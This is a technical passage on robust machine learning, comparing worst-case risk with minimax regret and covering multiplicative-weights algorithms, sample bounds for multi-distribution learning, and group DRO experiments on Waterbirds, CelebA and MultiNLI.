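| c | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret picks b and DRO picks c. The choice of b is hard to defend here, because c is 0.01 worse than b on the first distribution but 0.5 better on the second.

Predictor a causes this. Neither objective would choose it, but it sets the benchmark on the first distribution at 0, which makes b and c look bad there. If we remove a from the class, that benchmark becomes 0.5, the worst-case regrets of b and c become 0.5 and 0.01, and minimax regret also picks c. DRO ranks b and c the same way regardless of what else is in the class. Agarwal and Zhang expect this problem when the best predictors for different distributions differ greatly, possibly because of overfitting. A large, flexible class is more likely to contain a predictor that, like a, does well only on a particular distribution.

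### What the regret bound adds

Suppose the estimated and true risks differ by at most e for every predictor and every weighting, which the earlier argument from Bernstein's inequality and the union bound provides. The estimated smallest risk under each weighting is then also within e of the true one. So each regret has an error of at most 2e, and the learner's predictor f̂ satisfies, for every w in W,

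Regret_w(f̂) ≤ (smallest worst-case regret in F) + 4e.

The earlier bound on DRO's risk was the smallest worst-case risk in F plus 2e. Suppose F contains a predictor f* whose risk is within t of the best under every weighting w. Minimax regret then guarantees a risk of at most R_w(f*) + t + 4e under each w, while DRO guarantees only the largest risk of f* over all weightings, plus 2e. If f* errs on 2% of a quiet group and 30% of a noisy one, the regret bound for the quiet group is 2% + t + 4e, and the DRO bound is 30% + 2e.

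A weaker guarantee doesn't always mean a worse predictor. Agarwal and Zhang illustrate the two bounds with bell curves that have the same mean but different variances. With unlimited data, DRO finds that mean, because it is the best estimate even for the noisiest curve, but on a finite sample DRO relies on the noisiest data. With 1,000 examples from each of two curves with variances of 0.25 and 0.01, DRO returns the average of the examples from the noisier curve, which has a standard error of 0.016. Minimax regret returns the midpoint of the two curves' sample averages, which has a standard error of 0.008. ERM returns the same estimate here, since the midpoint is also the average of all the data.

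The guarantee also holds for mixtures of the groups. No predictor can have lower risk on a mixture than the average of the lowest risks achievable on each group, so the regret on a mixture is at most the average of the group regrets. Freni and colleagues prove that the worst case is always a single group, as it is for risk. They also consider new environments where the inputs have the same distribution as in training and the true regression function is an average of the training ones. If the predictor class contains all such averages, the regret in a new environment is at most the worst regret in training. The same bound can fail for mean squared error itself, because the new environment may be noisier.

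The closed form for capped weights also extends to regret. The learner applies the CVaR formula to the difference in loss between f and a rival predictor, then takes the largest value over all rivals.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy for acting in a range of environments. It proves that a policy is within ε of the best under every distribution of environments if and only if its worst-case expected regret is within ε of the minimum. This equivalence requires a single policy that is best in every environment. The coin example with two estimates has no such choice, since even the better one has a regret of 0.03.

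### Faster learning under squared loss

The margin e shrinks as 1/√n. Agarwal and Zhang improve on this for squared loss and a convex class, meaning one that contains every average of two of its members. Let r* be the smallest worst-case regret in the class and B the largest weight, and let L again be the logarithm that counts predictors and weightings. With predictions and labels between −1 and 1, their bound is, for every w in W,

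Regret_w(f̂) ≤ r* + C(√(r*BL/n) + BL/n),

where C is a constant.

The improvement comes from estimating a difference of two losses instead of a single loss. Let f_w be the best predictor under w. Then

(f − y)² − (f_w − y)² = (f − f_w)(f + f_w − 2y).

The last factor is at most 4 in size, so the square of the difference is at most 16(f − f_w)². In a convex class, the average of (f − f_w)² under w is at most Regret_w(f), because the risk can't fall at first as we move from f_w towards f, and the curvature of squared loss then makes it rise by at least the squared distance. With weights of at most B, the variance of the weighted difference is therefore at most 16B·Regret_w(f). If f is nearly as good as f_w, their losses nearly match, so the difference between them is easy to estimate.

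For a predictor with regret r, the main term of Bernstein's inequality gives a margin of about √(32BrL/n). The sample can make this predictor look as good as f_w only if r is no larger than the margin, which means r is at most about 32BL/n. When r* is zero, halving the regret takes twice as much data instead of four times as much.

DRO doesn't achieve this rate in general. Agarwal and Zhang prove this with two distributions whose means are 1 apart. Each outcome lies 1 above or 1 below its mean with equal chance, and about half the sample comes from each distribution. The best DRO estimate is the midpoint of the means, with a risk of 1 + 0.5² = 1.25 under both distributions. With 10,000 examples, the estimate from the sample is typically off by about 0.01, which puts it 0.51 away from one of the means and makes the worst-case risk about 0.01 too high. The excess risk is proportional to the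 error, which shrinks as 1/√n, because DRO's solution lies where two risk curves cross. At the bottom of a single risk curve, an error of 0.01 would add only 0.0001.

Minimax regret does no better in the same example, although they use this result to argue for it. It picks the midpoint of the two sample averages, which is also off by about 0.01, and its worst-case regret exceeds the minimum of 0.25 by about 0.01. This agrees with their theorem, because r* is 0.25 here and the term √(r*BL/n) shrinks only as 1/√n. The theorem also gives a simpler bound, a constant multiple of r* plus a term of order BL/n, but that allows a regret well above r* however large the sample is. The fast rate therefore requires r* to be zero or close to it, which means one predictor is nearly best under every weighting. Mo and colleagues reach the same conclusion for learning from groups.

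### Scaling the regret of each distribution

In the basic regret bound, e is the margin for the hardest weighting in the family. If the family includes a 1% group, the guarantee for the whole population is as loose as the one for that group. Agarwal and Zhang fix this by dividing each regret by

c_w = ŝ_w + B_w/√n,

where ŝ_w² is the average of w² on the sample and B_w is the largest value of w. The learner minimises the largest scaled regret. For every w, the regret is then at most

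c_w × (smallest worst-case scaled regret in F) + C L (√(s_w/n) + B_w/n),

where s_w is the second moment of w. The last term now depends only on the weighting in question. One price is that L multiplies it in full, where the earlier margin had √L. For L = 20 this makes the term about 4.5 times as large.

The scaling helps most under a condition called alignment, in which a single predictor in the class attains the smallest risk under every weighting. The first term is then zero, and each weighting has a margin suited to its own second moment. The margin for a 1% group is about ten times that for the unweighted population, but this larger margin no longer applies to the population too. Alignment holds under covariate shift if the class contains a predictor that is best at every input.

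Without alignment, scaling can lead the learner to pick a predictor that does poorly on a small group. In the two-group example from the start, f1 has a regret of 30 points on group B and f2 has a regret of 6 points on group A. With 10,000 examples and B at 10% of the population, the scaled regrets are about 9.2 and 5.6, so the learner still picks f2. If B makes up only 1% and the error rates stay the same, the scaled regrets are about 2.7 and 5.9, so the learner picks f1, which has an error rate of 40% on group B where 10% was possible. Unscaled minimax regret picks f2 in both cases.

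### Experiments with noisy groups

Hastings and colleagues compared the objectives on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with four groups defined by hair colour and gender. They measured how far accuracy on each group fell below the best attainable. On the standard data, the largest shortfall was 10.0 points for both DRO and minimax regret. On a version with added noise, it was 28.9 points for DRO and still 10.0 for minimax regret. Their average accuracy was almost the same, at 73.2% for DRO and 73.9% for minimax regret. DRO's largest shortfalls were on blond men and blond women.

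Their main criticism of minimax regret is that it takes a lot of computation, because the learner first has to find the smallest risk for every group. On the standard data, DRO took 4.8 hours. Minimax regret took 5.0 hours, plus 7.5 for four separate ERM runs, one per group. Their own method avoids those runs by training a second network to find patterns in the errors, and took 7.5 hours in total. For squared loss it has the same target as minimax regret, but its results on CelebA were mixed. Its largest shortfall was 13.3 points on the standard data and 10.0 on the noisy version, and its average accuracy was two to three points lower than minimax regret's. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, reduce the computation by estimating the smallest risks during the main training.

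Mo and colleagues tested linear models on simulated data with 100 groups. The worst-case regret of group DRO rose substantially as noise levels differed more between groups, while that of minimax regret and ERM stayed stable. ERM did badly when the mix of groups changed, rather than the noise levels. They then used records of 41,799 kidney transplants from 100 centres to predict how long a transplant would last. On the original data, all the methods had similar worst-case regret, with ERM slightly ahead. Minimax regret clearly beat group DRO only after they added noise to the records of one centre. These tests measured success by regret, which favours a method that minimises it.

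*Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) provides a fairer test of the two objectives. The task is to compress data from several sources into a few dimensions and then reconstruct it. The amount of noise in the training data varied by source. Methods were then judged by their worst reconstruction error, which is a risk, on test data without this noise. Minimising worst-case regret gave a lower error than minimising worst-case reconstruction error directly. Without the added noise in training, the two did about equally well in one of the settings. So if the noise comes from how the training data was collected and will be absent at deployment, regret can be the better training objective even for someone who only cares about risk.

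### Total loss or avoidable error

Worst-case risk is the right objective when harm depends on the loss itself. A supplier might pay a penalty equal to the squared error of a forecast and go bankrupt if the average penalty exceeds 0.27 under either distribution in the coin example. An estimate of 0.6 keeps the average penalty at 0.26 or below, while 0.3 leads to 0.29 on the coin. The supplier should choose 0.6, because penalties caused by noise count toward bankruptcy as much as any others.

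Regret is the better objective when the aim is to avoid mistakes that a better predictor wouldn't make. Suppose a company is choosing between two speech recognisers for use in offices and on building sites. The first gets 3% of words wrong in offices and 42% on sites, and the second gets 15% and 41%. If the best possible error rates are 3% and 40%, the first recogniser has a worst-case regret of 2 points and the second has 12. DRO minimises worst-case risk, so it selects the second, which lowers the error rate on sites by 1 point but raises it in offices by 12.

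But "avoidable" here only means avoidable by some predictor in the class, using the inputs the learner has. Suppose the 40% came from an accent that none of the available recognisers handles well. The regret for those speakers would still be close to zero, although a different model or better recordings might help them a great deal. A learner who looks only at regret would miss this problem, which worst-case risk makes visible.

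The choice matters less when noise levels are similar across distributions, since subtracting the same number from every risk leaves the ranking of predictors unchanged. The learner can then use worst-case risk and avoid estimating each distribution's smallest risk. Freni and colleagues trained random forests to predict house prices, minimising the largest mean squared error across 20 Californian counties, and tested them on five others. In four of five such splits, the error on the worst test county was lower than with an ordinary random forest. In the fifth it was higher, at 0.65 against 0.53.

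## Solving the minimax problem as a repeated game, and learning from several sources

The worst case over a general list of weightings has no closed form, unlike the worst case over capped weights or a divergence ball. Agarwal and Zhang handle the general case with a method that goes back to work by Freund and Schapire in the 1990s. The learner and the adversary play their game many times, and the adversary adjusts a little after each round. Agarwal and Zhang describe the method for regret, and leaving out the term that regret subtracts from the loss gives the version for DRO.

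### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

The adversary keeps a probability ρ(w) for every weighting w in the family. All the probabilities start equal. Each round then has three steps.

1. The learner averages the weightings, using the current probabilities, and fits a predictor f_t to the sample under this mixed weighting. This is ordinary weighted ERM.
2. The adversary computes R̂_w(f_t), the estimated risk of the new predictor, for every weighting in the list.
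3. The adversary multiplies each ρ(w) by exp(η R̂_w(f_t)) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The step size η controls how fast the probabilities move.

After T rounds, the output is one of f_1, ..., f_T, picked at random with equal chances.

Two facts explain why this works. Let v be the smallest worst-case risk on the sample that any single predictor attains. Since f_t is the best fit to the mixed weighting, its mixed risk is at most v. The other fact is a standard theorem about the exponential update. Over T rounds, the adversary's average payoff falls short of what the best fixed weighting would have earned by at most ln|W|/(ηT) + ηB², where B is the largest weight. The best choice of η makes this 2B√(ln|W|/T). So for every w in the family,

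(1/T) Σ R̂_w(f_t) ≤ v + 2B√(ln|W|/T).

The left-hand side is the expected risk of the random predictor under w, so its worst-case risk on the sample is within that margin of the best possible.

The error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the list's length, |W|, but computing time grows linearly with |W| because the adversary has to evaluate every weighting in every round. Agarwal and Zhang suggest n² rounds, which reduces the optimisation error to order B/n, apart from the logarithm. This is more rounds than the usual 1/√n margin requires. In the earlier example with 10,000 examples, 1,000 predictors and 20 weightings with B = 10, the optimisation error matches the statistical margin of 0.17 after about 44,000 rounds, rather than the suggested 100 million. If each weighting isolates a group and the learner normalises the weights, the payoffs are group error rates, which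 never exceed 1, so 1 replaces B in the bound and about 440 rounds are enough. Long, unstructured lists remain a problem, which Agarwal and Zhang leave to future research.

A divergence ball contains infinitely many weightings, but the adversary can keep just one weight per training example. Namkoong and Duchi use this approach for convex losses in *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences* (2016). Each round draws a single example according to the adversary's weights. The learner takes a gradient step on it, and the adversary adjusts that example's weight and moves the weights back into the ball. For k = 2, a search tree lets the adversary do this in order log n time per round. Stochastic gradient descent on a closed form of the problem failed in their simulations because the gradients can become extremely variable. With a radius of ρ/n, the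 game needs on the order of (C + ρ)/ε² rounds to reach accuracy ε, compared with C/ε² for ERM, where C depends on the loss and the range of the parameters. The game therefore needs few extra rounds when the radius shrinks like this, but for a fixed radius, ρ grows in proportion to n, and so does the number of extra rounds.

### Three rounds with two groups

In the two-group example, f1 errs on 2% of group A and 40% of group B, and f2 errs on 8% and 10%. The list has two weightings, one for each group. Starting from equal probabilities, the learner would pick f2 immediately. To show how the update works, we instead start from the training proportions, which put 10% probability on B, and set η = 2.

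| Round | Probability of B | Mixed error of f1 | Mixed error of f2 | Learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.8% | 8.2% | f1 |
| 2 | 19.2% | 9.3% | 8.4% | f2 |
| 3 | 19.8% | 9.5% | 8.4% | f2 |

After round 1, the adversary multiplies the probability of B by exp(2 × 0.40) and that of A by exp(2 × 0.02). This raises the probability of B above 1/6, where f2 becomes the better predictor. Because f2 is only slightly worse on B than on A, the probability of B then rises slowly, and the learner never goes back to f1.

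A random choice among the three predictors errs on 6% of group A and 20% of group B. The error on B is still far from the minimax value of 10%, but after T rounds it is 10 + 30/T per cent, so it falls to 11% after 30 rounds.

### When one fixed reweighting gives the same answer

In this example, plain ERM on any population with more than 1/6 from group B also picks f2, so anyone who knew to use such a population could have skipped the game. The same is true of convex problems in general, where plain ERM is enough if the right group proportions are known.

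In the earlier problem of estimating a number under squared loss, the outcome is always 0.1 under one distribution and has mean 0.5 and, say, variance 0.08 under the other. DRO estimates 0.4, where both risks are 0.09. A population with 25% from the first distribution and 75% from the second has mean 0.4, so ERM on that population gives the same estimate. Near 0.4, raising the estimate increases the first risk at a rate of 0.6 and reduces the second at a rate of 0.2. Weighted 25 to 75, these changes cancel.

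Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, prove that such proportions always exist for a finite list of distributions with differentiable risks. If no mixture of the gradients were zero at the DRO solution, a small step in some direction would lower all the risks, including the largest, so the solution would not be optimal. The DRO solution is therefore a stationary point of the ordinary risk under some mixture of the distributions. If the loss is convex in the parameters, every stationary point is a minimum, so the DRO solution is an ordinary fit to that mixture.

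The proportions of the right mixture depend on the loss, the predictors and the noise, so one can't simply collect that mixture in advance instead of using DRO. If the variance in the example rises from 0.08 to 0.16, the proportions change from 25:75 to 0:100. Słowik and Bottou also prove a converse, that a predictor fitted to any mixture solves (at least locally) a DRO problem in which one first subtracts a constant from each distribution's risk. The constant is the fitted predictor's own risk on that distribution. Minimax regret instead subtracts the smallest attainable risk on each distribution, and many other choices are possible. Słowik and Bottou conclude that DRO doesn't settle how much each group should count, because someone still has to decide that by choosing the constants. In their illustration, a linear classifier trained by ERM is right on 97% of a majority and 58% of a minority,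 while one trained by DRO is right on 83% and 82%. Any compromise between the two would be justified by some other set of constants.

The equivalence suggests a way to avoid a random output. Słowik and Bottou describe a typical algorithm that keeps a running average of the adversary's probabilities and trains a single model on the mixture those probabilities define.

Without convexity, the equivalence can fail. Their counterexample has one parameter u and two risks, tanh(1 + u) and tanh(1 − u), each with a tiny multiple of u² added. The larger risk is minimised at u = 0, where both are about 0.76. The equal mixture of the two risks is stationary there, but at a local maximum, so a learner who minimises it moves away from 0 in one direction or the other, and one of the two risks rises towards 1.

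A finite list of predictors isn't convex either. Suppose a is always right on one distribution and always wrong on the other, b is the reverse, and c is wrong 60% of the time on both. DRO picks c. But under any mixture of the two distributions, a or b has an error of at most 50%, so no reweighting makes ERM pick c. The smallest risk on each distribution is zero, so regret equals risk here, and the example also contradicts Agarwal and Zhang's statement of the equivalence for regret, which has no convexity condition. A random choice between a and b has an expected error of 50% on each distribution, which is a lower worst-case error than any single predictor in the list has. The repeated game can find this random choice, but fitting one predictor to a single mixture can't.

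Infinite families need a further condition, because the proportions might keep spreading out and never converge to a distribution. Having all the examples lie in a bounded region, as images do, is enough. For very flexible models, the equivalence holds but matters little, because a network with almost no loss on every training example also has almost no loss under every mixture.

### Asking sources for data

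So far the learner has had to estimate the loss under every weighting from one fixed sample. Now suppose there are k sources, such as 20 hospitals, and the learner knows which is which and can request new labelled examples from any of them at any time. This is multi-distribution learning. For a class of VC dimension d and an accuracy of ε, the lower bound on the number of examples needed is of order (d + k)/ε², ignoring logarithms.

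The obvious method is to estimate the error of every predictor on every source. This takes about d/ε² examples per source, or dk/ε² in total. With d = 100, k = 20 and ε = 0.05, the total is 800,000 examples, ignoring constants, while the lower bound is 48,000. A single source would need 40,000, so a learner that reached the lower bound would need only 8,000 more examples to cover the other 19 hospitals.

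Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017), in *Collaborative PAC Learning*, showed that savings on this scale are possible when some predictor in the class makes no errors on any source. Their learner first fits a predictor to an equal mixture of all the sources. If the predictor's average error is at most ε/2, no more than half of the sources can have an error above ε. The learner tests the predictor on each source, sets aside the sources where it does well, and repeats the process with the rest. For 20 hospitals this takes at most five rounds. Each round needs about d/ε examples for fitting and 1/ε per source for testing. That is about (d + k)/ε, or 2,400 examples a round, compared with 40,000 in all for learning each source separately. Having k sources instead of one multiplied the number of examples needed by a factor of order ln k if each source could have its own predictor, and ln²k if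 all had to share one.

This argument fails when even the best predictor makes mistakes. If it errs on 30% of cases, an average error of 30% could come from 0% error on some sources and 60% on others.

### The game with fresh samples

In 2022, Haghtalab and colleagues handled imperfect predictors by playing this section's game with sources instead of weightings. The adversary keeps a probability for each source and raises it where the current predictor does badly. Their version needs very few examples per round because the errors in noisy payoffs average out over many rounds. For a finite class F, it needs about (ln|F| + k)/ε² examples in total. For infinite classes, they first used about dk/ε examples to build a finite set of representatives, and their bound includes this term.

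One way to avoid the representatives is to refit the predictor to fresh data in every round. Each round then needs d/ε² examples for fitting, and the game lasts about ln k/ε² rounds. Awasthi and colleagues analyse this version in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023), the open problem mentioned earlier. The method needs d/ε⁴ + k/ε² examples, so for 20 hospitals it is worse than the obvious method. They also find that the requirement falls to about 100d/ε² + k/ε² if the learner accepts a worst-case error of 1.1 times the best possible, plus ε.

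Two groups of researchers solved the open problem independently in December 2023, and the bounds now compare as follows, again without constants and logarithms.

| Method | Examples | d = 100, k = 20, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate every predictor on every source | dk/ε² | 800,000 |
| Refit to fresh data in every round | d/ε⁴ + k/ε² | 16 million |
| Representatives, then the game (2022) | (d + k)/ε² + dk/ε | 88,000 |
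| Solutions of December 2023 | (d + k)/ε² | 48,000 |

The solution in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, by Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, keeps all the data it has drawn for fitting and adds to them only when necessary. Write p_i for the adversary's current probability of source i and n_i for the number of examples held from it. The learner estimates a predictor's mixed risk by averaging its losses on each source and weighting the averages by p_i. The variance of this estimate is at most

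Σ p_i²/n_i ≤ max p_i/n_i,

so a source with a probability of 1% needs only a hundredth of the examples that a source with probability 1 would need. Let N be of order (d + k)/ε². By a union bound, with d paying for the predictors and k for all possible mixtures, every predictor's mixed risk is accurate to within ε as long as n_i is at least N·p_i for every source.

Since the probabilities change, the learner must hold enough data from each source i for the largest value p_i has reached. The total is N times the sum of these largest values. If each of the 20 sources had nearly all the probability at some point, the sum would be close to 20, and the learner would need about as much data as if it drew N examples from every source.

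Most of the proof shows that this can't happen. The step size is proportional to ε, so the adversary changes the probabilities slowly. Doubling a source's probability from 1/8 to 1/4 takes at least on the order of 1/ε² rounds, and the whole game lasts only ln k times as long. At most eight sources can have a probability of 1/8 or more at the same time, so only a logarithmic number can ever reach 1/4. A more delicate version of this argument covers smaller probabilities, and the sum of the sources' largest probabilities is at most logarithmic in k, d and 1/ε.

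The algorithm estimates the adversary's payoffs from separate, fresh examples. In each round it draws about k of them in total, up to logarithmic factors, with more from sources that have had a high probability. Over all the rounds, this adds k/ε² examples.

Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, reaches nearly the same bound by a different method. The number of rounds needed grows with the square of the payoffs' range. If a predictor's errors on the sources differ by at most about √ε instead of 1, about 1/ε rounds are enough instead of 1/ε². To get such predictors, Peng runs a cruder multi-distribution learner inside each round, which reduces the total number of samples from (d + k)/ε⁴ to (d + k)/ε³. Repeating this with the improved learner as the inner one lowers the exponent to 8/3, then 5/2, and so on towards 2. The remaining factor grows more slowly than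 any power of k/ε, but the computing time is exponential. The method of Zhang, Zhan and colleagues needs only a routine for ERM, so it is faster whenever ERM is fast.

### Accuracy on every source is not necessary

The earlier guarantee for DRO relied on uniform convergence. Peng notes that dk/ε² examples are both necessary and sufficient for uniform convergence on all k sources. The game succeeds with far fewer examples, so it must leave many of the estimates inaccurate.

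With 48,000 examples spread over 20 hospitals, a typical hospital supplies 2,400. Error estimates from a sample that size can be off by as much as about √(d/n), or 20 percentage points, again before constants, so some predictors in the class may look that much better at the hospital than they are. The learner still ends up within 5 points of the best worst-case error, because it never relies on those estimates. It fits predictors to mixtures, where a hospital with a small probability contributes little error, and it tests only the predictors it has fitted. If one of them does badly at some hospital, the test reveals it. The adversary then raises that hospital's probability, and the learner collects more data there.

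The saving therefore depends on being able to request more data, so the earlier lower bound of order dk/ε² still holds for data collected in advance.

The constants also matter. The published algorithm of Zhang, Zhan and colleagues uses a base sample size (the N above) of about 3 × 10¹³ for the 20 hospitals at 95% confidence. Tosh and Hsu's bound, applied to each hospital separately, would guarantee the same accuracy from about nine billion examples. So at this size the obvious method has the better proven guarantee, and the new bounds mainly describe how the requirement grows with d, k and 1/ε.

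When the best predictor makes few mistakes, the requirement is smaller. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, prove a bound of order

(d + k)(ν + ε)/ε²,

where ν is the best worst-case error in the class. For the 20 hospitals this gives 2,400 examples if ν is zero, as in the work of Blum and colleagues, 4,800 if ν is 5% and 16,800 if it is 30%.

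### How many rounds of sampling

Going back to the sources hundreds of times may be impractical. A hospital, for example, can label a batch of scans but won't wait for a new request after every model update. In *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) work out how limiting the number of rounds affects the number of samples needed.

If some predictor is right about everything, a learner with r rounds needs about (k^(2/r)·d + k)/ε examples, and no method can reduce the factor k^(2/r) below roughly k^(1/r). A more careful method for three rounds needs about (d√k + k)/ε. For the 20 hospitals, the learner needs 40,000 examples in one round, about 9,300 in three, and 2,400 when the number of rounds is on the order of ln k, so most of the saving comes from the first few rounds.

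Their lower bound uses sources that differ in difficulty. Suppose there are 100 sources. One needs d examples, ten need d/10 each, and the rest need d/100 each. Data from one source give no information about another, and the learner cannot tell a hard source from an easier one until it has drawn enough examples from it. A learner with three rounds first draws d/100 examples from every source, which is enough for the easy ones. It then draws d/10 from each of the 11 that remain, and finally d from the last. The total is about 3d. With two rounds, it could draw d/10 from all 100 sources in the first round or d from each of the 11 in the second, and either way it needs more than 10d. With one round it needs 100d.

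For imperfect predictors, the earlier algorithms used at least ln k/ε² rounds, which is about 1,200 for the 20 hospitals. The new algorithm needs about √k rounds, up to logarithmic factors, and this main term doesn't depend on the accuracy ε. It uses the same number of examples, (d + k)/ε². Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao also show that the number of rounds must grow as a power of k in an abstract version of the problem that covers most existing algorithms. Using only a few rounds would therefore require a different kind of method.

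### Label noise and the cost of testing

The 1/ε bound assumes that some predictor in the class is perfect, while the 1/ε² bound assumes nothing about how the labels relate to the class. Many real problems lie in between. One predictor in the class is the best possible for every input and every source, but some labels are wrong at random. A single source with limited noise of this kind still needs only about d/ε examples, so one might expect k sources to need about (d + k)/ε.

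In February 2026, Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet proved that this is false. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* contains a lower bound of order

d/ε + k·min(1/ε², d/ε)

for a noise rate of 25%, even if every source may have its own predictor. An algorithm of theirs matches it up to logarithms when the noise rates are known.

The learner needs the extra examples to test which sources its current predictor already serves well, which it must know in order to share data across sources. Without noise, 100 examples are enough, because a predictor with an error of 5% or more will almost certainly make a mistake on at least one of them. With 25% noise, even the best predictor appears to be wrong a quarter of the time, so the learner has to tell an error of 25% from one of 30%. That takes several hundred examples per source, and the number grows as 1/ε² as the gap ε between the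 two error rates shrinks.

The learner could avoid this if it already had a nearly optimal predictor for the source, because it could compare the predictor being tested with that one on the same examples. The noise affects both alike and mostly cancels, so about 1/ε examples would be enough. But finding a nearly optimal predictor takes d/ε examples and amounts to learning the source separately. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that there is no other way around the original problem, and that testing k sources takes k times as many examples as testing one.

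For the 20 hospitals at ε = 0.05, the lower bound is 2,000 + 8,000 = 10,000 examples. This is more than the hoped-for 2,400 but less than the 40,000 for learning each hospital separately, so sharing still helps. It stops helping when ε falls below 1/d, which is 0.01 here. At ε = 0.001, the bound is about 2.1 million and learning separately takes 2 million, but the difference isn't meaningful because these figures ignore constants.

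The number of examples needed also depends on the benchmark. The bounds so far compare the learner's error on each source with a known noise level or with the worst source's best error. Matching each source's own best error when it is unknown takes a further k√d/ε examples, or 4,000 in the first case. This is the regret criterion of the previous section applied to each source, so with noisy labels it takes more data as well as more computation.

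### Replacing the random output

In the game for imperfect predictors, the output is a random choice among the rounds' predictors, and the guarantee holds on average over that choice. The chosen predictor may still do badly for patients at a particular hospital. Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, give an example with k sources and k predictors, where each predictor is always wrong on a different source and always right on the others. A random choice among them has an expected error of 1/k on every source, but anyone who draws one predictor and keeps using it will always be wrong on one source.

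A majority vote would solve that example, since all but one of the predictors are right on any given source. If the loss is convex and the predictions are numbers, averaging the predictions is at least as good as choosing one at random. When predictions are yes/no and sources disagree about labels, no such shortcut works in general. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017) showed in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* that replacing the random solution with a single one is NP-hard for a broader class of robust problems. Larsen and colleagues later proved hardness for multi-distribution learning itself, even when ERM is easy and the learner knows all the distributions exactly.

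The proof uses pairs of sources. Both sources in a pair produce the same set of inputs, but one labels all of them "yes" and the other labels all of them "no". A coin flip has an error of 50% on every source. A fixed predictor can match this only if it labels exactly half of the inputs in every set "yes". When the sets overlap, it is NP-hard to tell whether some labelling splits every set in half or every labelling is clearly unbalanced on some set. A fast learner that outputs a single predictor could tell these two cases apart.

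Restricting the output to one predictor from the original class can also increase the number of examples needed. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues prove that it can take dk/ε² examples, which cancels the entire reduction in sample size. A single predictor from outside the class might avoid this, but it is still unknown whether a learner with unlimited computing time can find one from few examples.

The hardness disappears when the sources agree on how likely each label is for a given input, as under covariate shift. In that case, Larsen and colleagues draw a random predictor separately for each possible input and fix its answer for that input. Over many inputs, the effects of these random choices average out on all the sources at once. The effects on very common inputs don't average out, so the algorithm draws about 1/ε² extra examples from each source to find those inputs and treats them separately.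 The total number of examples is still of order (d + k)/ε², up to logarithmic factors, for any finite set of possible inputs.

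## Neural networks trained for the worst group

The repeated game has guarantees when the loss is convex or when a routine can find the best predictor for any mixture, but neither condition is guaranteed when training a neural network. Another problem is that large networks can often fit every training example, whatever its group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) showed how this affects group DRO.

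### One gradient step per round

The method of Sagawa and colleagues needs a group label on every training example. The network doesn't receive the label as an input, so it isn't needed at deployment. The algorithm plays the repeated game with one probability per group, but each round uses a single example, drawn from a group picked uniformly at random. The adversary updates that group's probability based on the example's loss. The learner then takes one gradient step on the example, scaled by the new probability, instead of refitting the whole predictor. Training takes less than 5% longer than usual. An older algorithm for group DRO moved straight to the group with the highest average loss, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. If the loss is convex, the worst-case loss of the averaged parameters is within order 1/√T of the best possible after T steps. This guarantee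 doesn't cover neural networks, so the evidence for using the algorithm on them is experimental.

### Three datasets with a misleading clue

In each of the three datasets, a feature that has nothing to do with the task usually predicts the label. This is called a spurious correlation. Each combination of label and feature value forms a group, and the smallest groups contain the examples where the feature points to the wrong label.

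| Data | Task | Misleading feature | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Negations such as "never" | 206,175 | 1,521 sentences that follow and contain a negation |

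For the images they used ResNet50, a standard image network, and for the sentences BERT, a language model. Both had already learned general features from other data. The accuracies on test data, in per cent, were:

| Training | Data | Average: ERM | Average: DRO | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
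| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard training, both methods classified at least 99% of the worst group's *training* examples correctly, and DRO helped only on Waterbirds. An L2 penalty adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss, which makes it harder to fit every example. Sagawa and colleagues raised it to 10,000 times its usual strength for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. Early stopping ends training before the network has fitted everything. With either restriction, DRO's worst-group accuracy rose well above that of ERM. (A stronger penalty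 didn't help BERT, so MultiNLI has no row for it.)

### Zero loss under every weighting

If a network f has zero loss on every training example, then R̂_w(f) is zero for every weighting w, and so is the estimated worst-case risk V̂(f). Since neither can be lower than zero, every such network minimizes both the ERM and DRO objectives, including networks that do very badly on new photographs of blond men.

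The guarantee from the start of the theory, V(f̂) ≤ V̂(f̂) + e, still holds in this case, but V̂(f̂) is zero, so only the generalisation gap e is left. On CelebA, DRO's worst group had an error of 0% in training and 58.9% in testing, and DRO cannot reduce an error that doesn't appear in the training data.

The 17-point gain on Waterbirds doesn't quite fit Sagawa and colleagues' conclusion that DRO doesn't improve on ERM in this regime. When several networks tie on the objective, the two methods can still end at different ones, depending on the path that training takes.

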